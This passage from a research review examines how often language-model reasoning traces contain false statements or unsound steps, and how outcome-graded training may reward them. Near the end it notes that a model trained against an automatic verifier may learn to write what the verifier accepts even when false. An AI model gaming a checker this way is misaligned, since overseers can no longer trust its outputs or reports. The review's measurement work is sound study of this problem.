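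A simpler method can work just as well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organise the human sample, then adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. In the example, the researcher could divide the 400 labels between flagged and passed sentences in proportion to the number of each, find the share of faulty sentences in each group, and average the two shares, weighted by group size. This gives the same interval as PPI++, about ±3.3 points, using only arithmetic. Researchers can use the formulas and software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to decide beforehand how many labels to collect.

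### What to report with an error rate

Fiedler gives a checklist for studies that use model judges, including the correction method, the validation design and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Traces need some further details because there are so many ways to count their errors. A published rate should come with:

- the model, the questions, the number of rollouts per question, and whether the sample includes wrong answers and raw traces;
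- the unit of counting, the denominator, and the rules for retracted, repeated and unverifiable claims;
- the number of traces or claims that the researchers discarded, with the reasons;
- the checker's version, prompt, threshold and sources, and the date of any web search;
- how the researchers drew the validation sample, who labelled it, whether they worked blind and how often they agreed;
- the number of faulty and correct items that the checker flagged and passed in that sample, with any sampling weights;
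- sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for each model and for the same unit as the published rate;
- both the uncorrected and the corrected rate, and the method of correction;
- a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction, and whether the calculation grouped the data by sentence, trace or question.

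## What the measured error rates show

Published error rates for reasoning traces range from a few per cent to more than half. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers sampled and how they counted errors, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested, which questions it was given, what unit was counted, and who or what checked for errors.

### Right-answer traces on trivia and story questions

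Atmakuru and Goyal measured how often false or unsupported facts appear in traces that end in the right answer. They took 200 such traces from each of six open models on each of two question sets, TriviaQA and QuALITY, and had a language model split every trace into sentences and label them. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. The models had to answer these questions from memory after further training on the texts.

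| Model | Stories: sentences per trace | Stories: hallucinated | Trivia: sentences per trace | Trivia: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 | 50% | 11.4 | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 51% | 13.1 | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9 | 44% | 13.2 | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.6 | 49% | 12.1 | 29% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2.7 | 54% | 12.6 | 39% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2.9 | 55% | 9.0 | 46% |

The story rates may be too high, because the researchers may have drawn the 200 traces only from those in which they had already found a false fact. If so, every trace would contain at least one hallucinated sentence, and Qwen3-4B's rate could not be lower than 49% (200 of 408 sentences). The reported figure is only five sentences above that minimum. For the other models, the minimum would be 35% to 42%. On trivia, where the traces are longer, it would be only 8% to 11%, so this problem matters much less there.

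Even so, the true rate on stories is probably not small. GPT-4.1-mini found an unsupported fact in a Qwen3-4B trace that reached the right answer for 1,955 of the 3,609 training questions (54%). Each trace has about two sentences, so if GPT-4.1-mini was right, at least a quarter of the sentences would be unsupported.

The reported rates could instead be too low if the totals include sentences with no factual content, but it is unclear whether they do. In the trivia trace about Niagara Falls that Atmakuru and Goyal reproduce, at least 6 of the 22 sentences make no claim, such as "Let me think" and "But I should confirm." If that share were typical and the totals included such sentences, Qwen3-8B's error rate would rise from 32% of all sentences to 44% of those that make a claim.

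The labels are the weakest part of the trivia figures. On QuALITY, the judge could compare each trace with the story, but checking a trivia claim requires outside evidence, and it is unclear whether the judge could search the web when labelling sentences. Atmakuru and Goyal don't name the judge when they report the sentence rates, although they used GPT-4.1-mini for the other fact-checking in the study. They checked a sample of individual trivia facts by hand but report no similar check of the sentence labels.

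The web-checked collection of trivia facts gives a more conservative estimate. Each fact came from a different training question, so for at least 15% to 28% of the questions, depending on the model, training rewarded a trace containing a statement that a web search confirmed to be false.

### What happens to the false statements that training rewards

Atmakuru and Goyal then tested whether the models learned the false statements they had been rewarded for. GPT-4.1-mini turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as the "correct" answer and three other options. For "Mount Everest is in Arizona", the question might be where Mount Everest is, and choosing Arizona would score 1. The researchers put these questions to the starting model and to eight versions saved at equal intervals during training. The memorization score for a statement is

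average score in the versions saved after the model wrote it − score in the last version saved before.

Suppose a model rejects Arizona just before the training update and chooses it in four of the six versions saved afterwards. The score is 4/6 − 0, or 67 percentage points. Averaged over all the statements and the six models, the scores were:

| Source of the false statements | Stories | Trivia |
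|---|---|---|
| Right-answer rollouts, which training rewarded | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Wrong-answer rollouts | −0.17 | −1.98 |

The average over both sets was 4.83 points for rewarded statements and 0.17 for statements from questions outside the training set. That comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also never trained on the second group's questions. The wrong-answer rollouts help isolate it, because training pushes the model away from them and recall of their false statements mostly fell.

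Other tests make it less likely that the result is an accident of the setup. After the update, the models were much more likely to write a rewarded false statement in response to the original question. Neither shuffling the answer options nor replacing Group Relative Policy Optimization with an older algorithm, PPO, changed the scores much. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the story scores by only half a point on average. After a second pass through the training questions, the models generally still recalled what they had memorized in the first.

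Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to the models' scores. On trivia, scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points. Mislabelling could shrink the measured difference, but at the label accuracy found in the hand check (87% and 91%), it would still be about 78% of the true difference, so mislabelling can't account for the lack of a large effect. Retraction probably matters so little because training rewards the false claim along with its correction.

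Memorization was generally strongest on the questions that were hardest for the model. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the size of the advantage explains this. With a reward of 1 or 0, a single correct rollout out of eight gets an advantage of about +2.6, while each of seven correct rollouts gets only about +0.4. Training therefore reinforces the false statements in a rare success much more strongly. Hard questions may also involve facts the model has learned less firmly, which would make a false belief easier to instil.

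These scores come from questions with four options, so they don't measure how often a model invents facts when it writes freely. Qwen3-8B chose the false statement in 76% of the story questions even before the training update, but it would not write that statement in 76% of its traces. The true answer is usually missing from the options. In a check of 200 questions from each set, the true answer was an option in none of the story questions and 39 of the trivia questions. A model may therefore choose the false statement only because it looks more plausible than the alternatives.

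Two further results partly answer this objection. In the 39 trivia questions that offered the true answer, the number of times models chose it fell from 27 to 15 over the first pass, while the number of times they chose the false one rose from 8 to 14. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. So the models did become more likely to choose rewarded falsehoods, but the size of this change can't be converted into extra false sentences per trace.

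### Questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong

Li and Ng looked at wrong answers instead. They compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on HaluEval-QA, in which a model has to pick the correct one of two candidate answers. They then drew 200 questions at random from those that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and sorted R1's failures by hand into four causes:

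- **Wrong reasoning:** an error in the trace led to a wrong answer. This was the most common cause.
- **Inconsistency:** the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong. This came second.
- **Overthinking:** the trace contained correct reasoning that could have led to the right answer, but the model continued and ended up with a wrong one.
- **Other:** for example, the output was incomplete or did not match the reference answer.

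This suggests that most of these failures began in the trace. It doesn't show how many began with a false fact, because the first category doesn't separate false facts from invalid inferences. In the second category, the trace may contain no error.

The sample also can't give a general error rate. It contains only R1's failures, so it leaves out every trace in which R1 made a false statement but still chose the right answer. It also leaves out the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, which would show V3's weaknesses instead. V3 was right 70.6% of the time and R1 51.8%, so if their mistakes were independent, these would make up about 15% of the questions.

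### Right answers from faulty mathematics

Among mathematics solutions that reach the right answer, the share with a faulty step rises with problem difficulty. In *ProcessBench*, it was 3.5% on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. This comparison is the best supported of its kind because experts labelled both sets by the same procedure. But the solutions were short and came from open models from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for the long traces of current reasoning models.

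DeltaBench has longer traces from reasoning models, but He and colleagues selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so we can't use its error rate to estimate how often such traces contain errors in general.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, asked how models reach right answers through unsound work. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward for the final answer only. Four annotators then examined its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws in the right-answer ones into six types:

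| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the right case | 18 |
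| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Only the last type clearly requires a false statement or a wrong calculation. For example, a model that divides by x without checking that x is nonzero may still make no false statement if x isn't zero. The share of unsound solutions can therefore be much higher than the share with factual errors.

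Some coincidences do involve false statements. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three moves: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift of 2 units up and a reflection in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. The model treated each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was right because two rounds return any point to its original position. But the trace gives the point's position before the last round as (7, −1), when it was really (7, 3). Recomputing each reflection and shift would not reveal this error, because the model carried out the moves correctly but attached the results to the wrong rounds.

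Miracle steps may occur when the model jumps to an answer it remembers. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that some answers may be easier to guess or approximate than others.

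Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an F1 of 0.90 against expert labels, judged additional solutions. It was instructed not to penalize errors that the solution later corrected, so its verdicts are closer to a count of uncorrected errors than of all false statements. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 57.9% of the problems, but the judge accepted a solution on only 26.7%. More than half of the problems that the model appeared able to solve therefore had no accepted solution. These percentages are shares of problems, not of solutions, and the competition has only 30 problems.

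Mang and colleagues also tested four closed models on 32 problems:

| Model | Unsound solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The study used these problems because every correct answer from its own small model rested on unsound reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems. The samples are also so small that, even for problems like these, GPT-5's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models can't be error rates for the full hidden traces, because outsiders can't see the raw traces.

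### Which rates can be compared

The table collects these rates with others from earlier studies. Ranges separated by "to" cover different models or difficulty levels.

| Study | Material | Unit | Error rate | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Right-answer trivia traces, six open models | Sentence | 27% to 46% | Language model |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Right-answer story traces, same models | Sentence | 44% to 55% | Language model with the story |
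| Zheng and colleagues | Right-answer mathematics solutions, twelve open models | Solution | 3.5% to 51.8% | Experts |
| Zhang | Right-answer grade-school solutions containing equations | Solution | About 20% | Program |
| Xu and colleagues | AIME 2024 traces, one 1.5-billion-parameter model | Step | 10% or 19% | Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5-mini |
| REVEAL | Short answers from three older models | Factual step | About 18% | Annotators, with 40 steps rechecked |
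| Berdoz and colleagues | Tents puzzles, three open models | Checkable claim | 10% if solved, 22% if failed | Program, after extraction by a model |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 selected mathematics problems, four closed models | Solution | 14% to 48% | Apparently experts |

Error rates can differ widely even for similar material. For right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, Zhang reports a rate of about 20%, while Zheng and colleagues report 3.5%. The two studies used different models and different methods of checking for errors. For example, Zhang's program counts reasonable rounding as an error, while Zheng and colleagues' experts would presumably accept it.

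Counting errors per trace instead of per sentence can reverse a ranking. For Qwen3-8B, hallucinated sentences were more common on stories (51%) than on trivia (32%). If errors were independent, about 82% of story traces of average length would contain at least one, compared with more than 99% of trivia traces. Errors tend to cluster, so the real shares are probably lower, but trivia traces are longer and still have many more sentences that could contain an error.

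Comparisons within a study are safer when the questions, unit and checker stay the same. The increase in error rate with difficulty in *ProcessBench* is a good example. On trivia, the error rate fell from 42% to 27% across the three smallest Qwen models, but this is weaker evidence that larger models make fewer errors because each model had its own selection of questions.

All the rates in the table come from mathematics, puzzles and short questions, so they can't be applied to medical advice, legal analysis or long research tasks done by AI agents. *FindTheFlaws* includes medical and legal material but doesn't show how often errors occur naturally. For closed models, the only rates in the table come from 2025 models on 32 unusually difficult cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models of October 2026 make false statements in their traces.

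### Does outcome-graded training make traces less accurate?

To show that outcome-graded training increases errors, researchers would need to measure the same model before and after training, on the same questions and with the same checker. They would also need to include traces that end in wrong answers. As a model improves, it starts to get harder questions right, and its traces on those questions may contain more errors. The error rate among right-answer traces could then rise even if the model became more accurate on every question.

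Atmakuru and Goyal come closest to a causal result, but their result is about recall. They report one sentence-level error rate per model, with no separate figures for before and after training. Rewarded false statements became easier to recall, but the models probably learned true statements too. Over two passes through the training questions, accuracy on new questions rose by about 9 points on stories and 3 on trivia. Overall, training could have raised or lowered the error rate in the traces. Researchers could find out with fairly little work by labelling 200 random rollouts from the starting model and 200 from the final one, on the same new questions.

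Mang and colleagues compared two ways of training the same base model on the same problems. One rewarded only the answer, and the other rewarded the whole solution, scored with a marking guide for each problem. There were 175 miracle steps with the first reward and 50 with the second, and neglected conditions were also less common with the second (113, compared with 232). This is good evidence that the choice of reward affects the reasoning. But they give these counts only for the two trained models, so we can't tell whether rewarding answers made the base model worse or merely failed to improve it.

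The same experiment also shows why unsound reasoning and factual errors need separate counts: a model can reason more soundly overall and still make more calculation errors. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118 under the second reward. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

Li and Ng argue directly that outcome-graded training increases hallucinations, but their before-and-after evidence concerns final answers. It also compares finished models that differ in more than one way:

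| Benchmark (% judged truthful or correct) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its chat model on all three benchmarks, but OpenAI's did better. Some of the lowest scores may not measure factual errors. One small model distilled from R1 scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA's two-choice questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Incomplete or unusable answers could explain part of that low score.

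Li and Ng also give a theoretical argument for how training could produce more false statements, but it doesn't show whether this happens in practice or by how much. When a model rarely reaches the right answer, its training signal is usually zero and occasionally large. If the probability of a right answer is p, the signal's standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its mean, a ratio of about 10 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%. Li and Ng argue that this makes training unstable on hard questions, and that the model has to keep trying varied answers, some of them false, to find one that earns a reward.

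They also compared ordinary outcome-graded training with their own method, which adds a reward for sentences that the evidence supports. Their method produced traces of similar length with higher factuality scores. As with the marking guides, this compares two trained models, not one model before and after training. A model trained against an automatic verifier may learn to write what that verifier accepts, even when it is false, so confirming the improvement would require human labels or a different checker.
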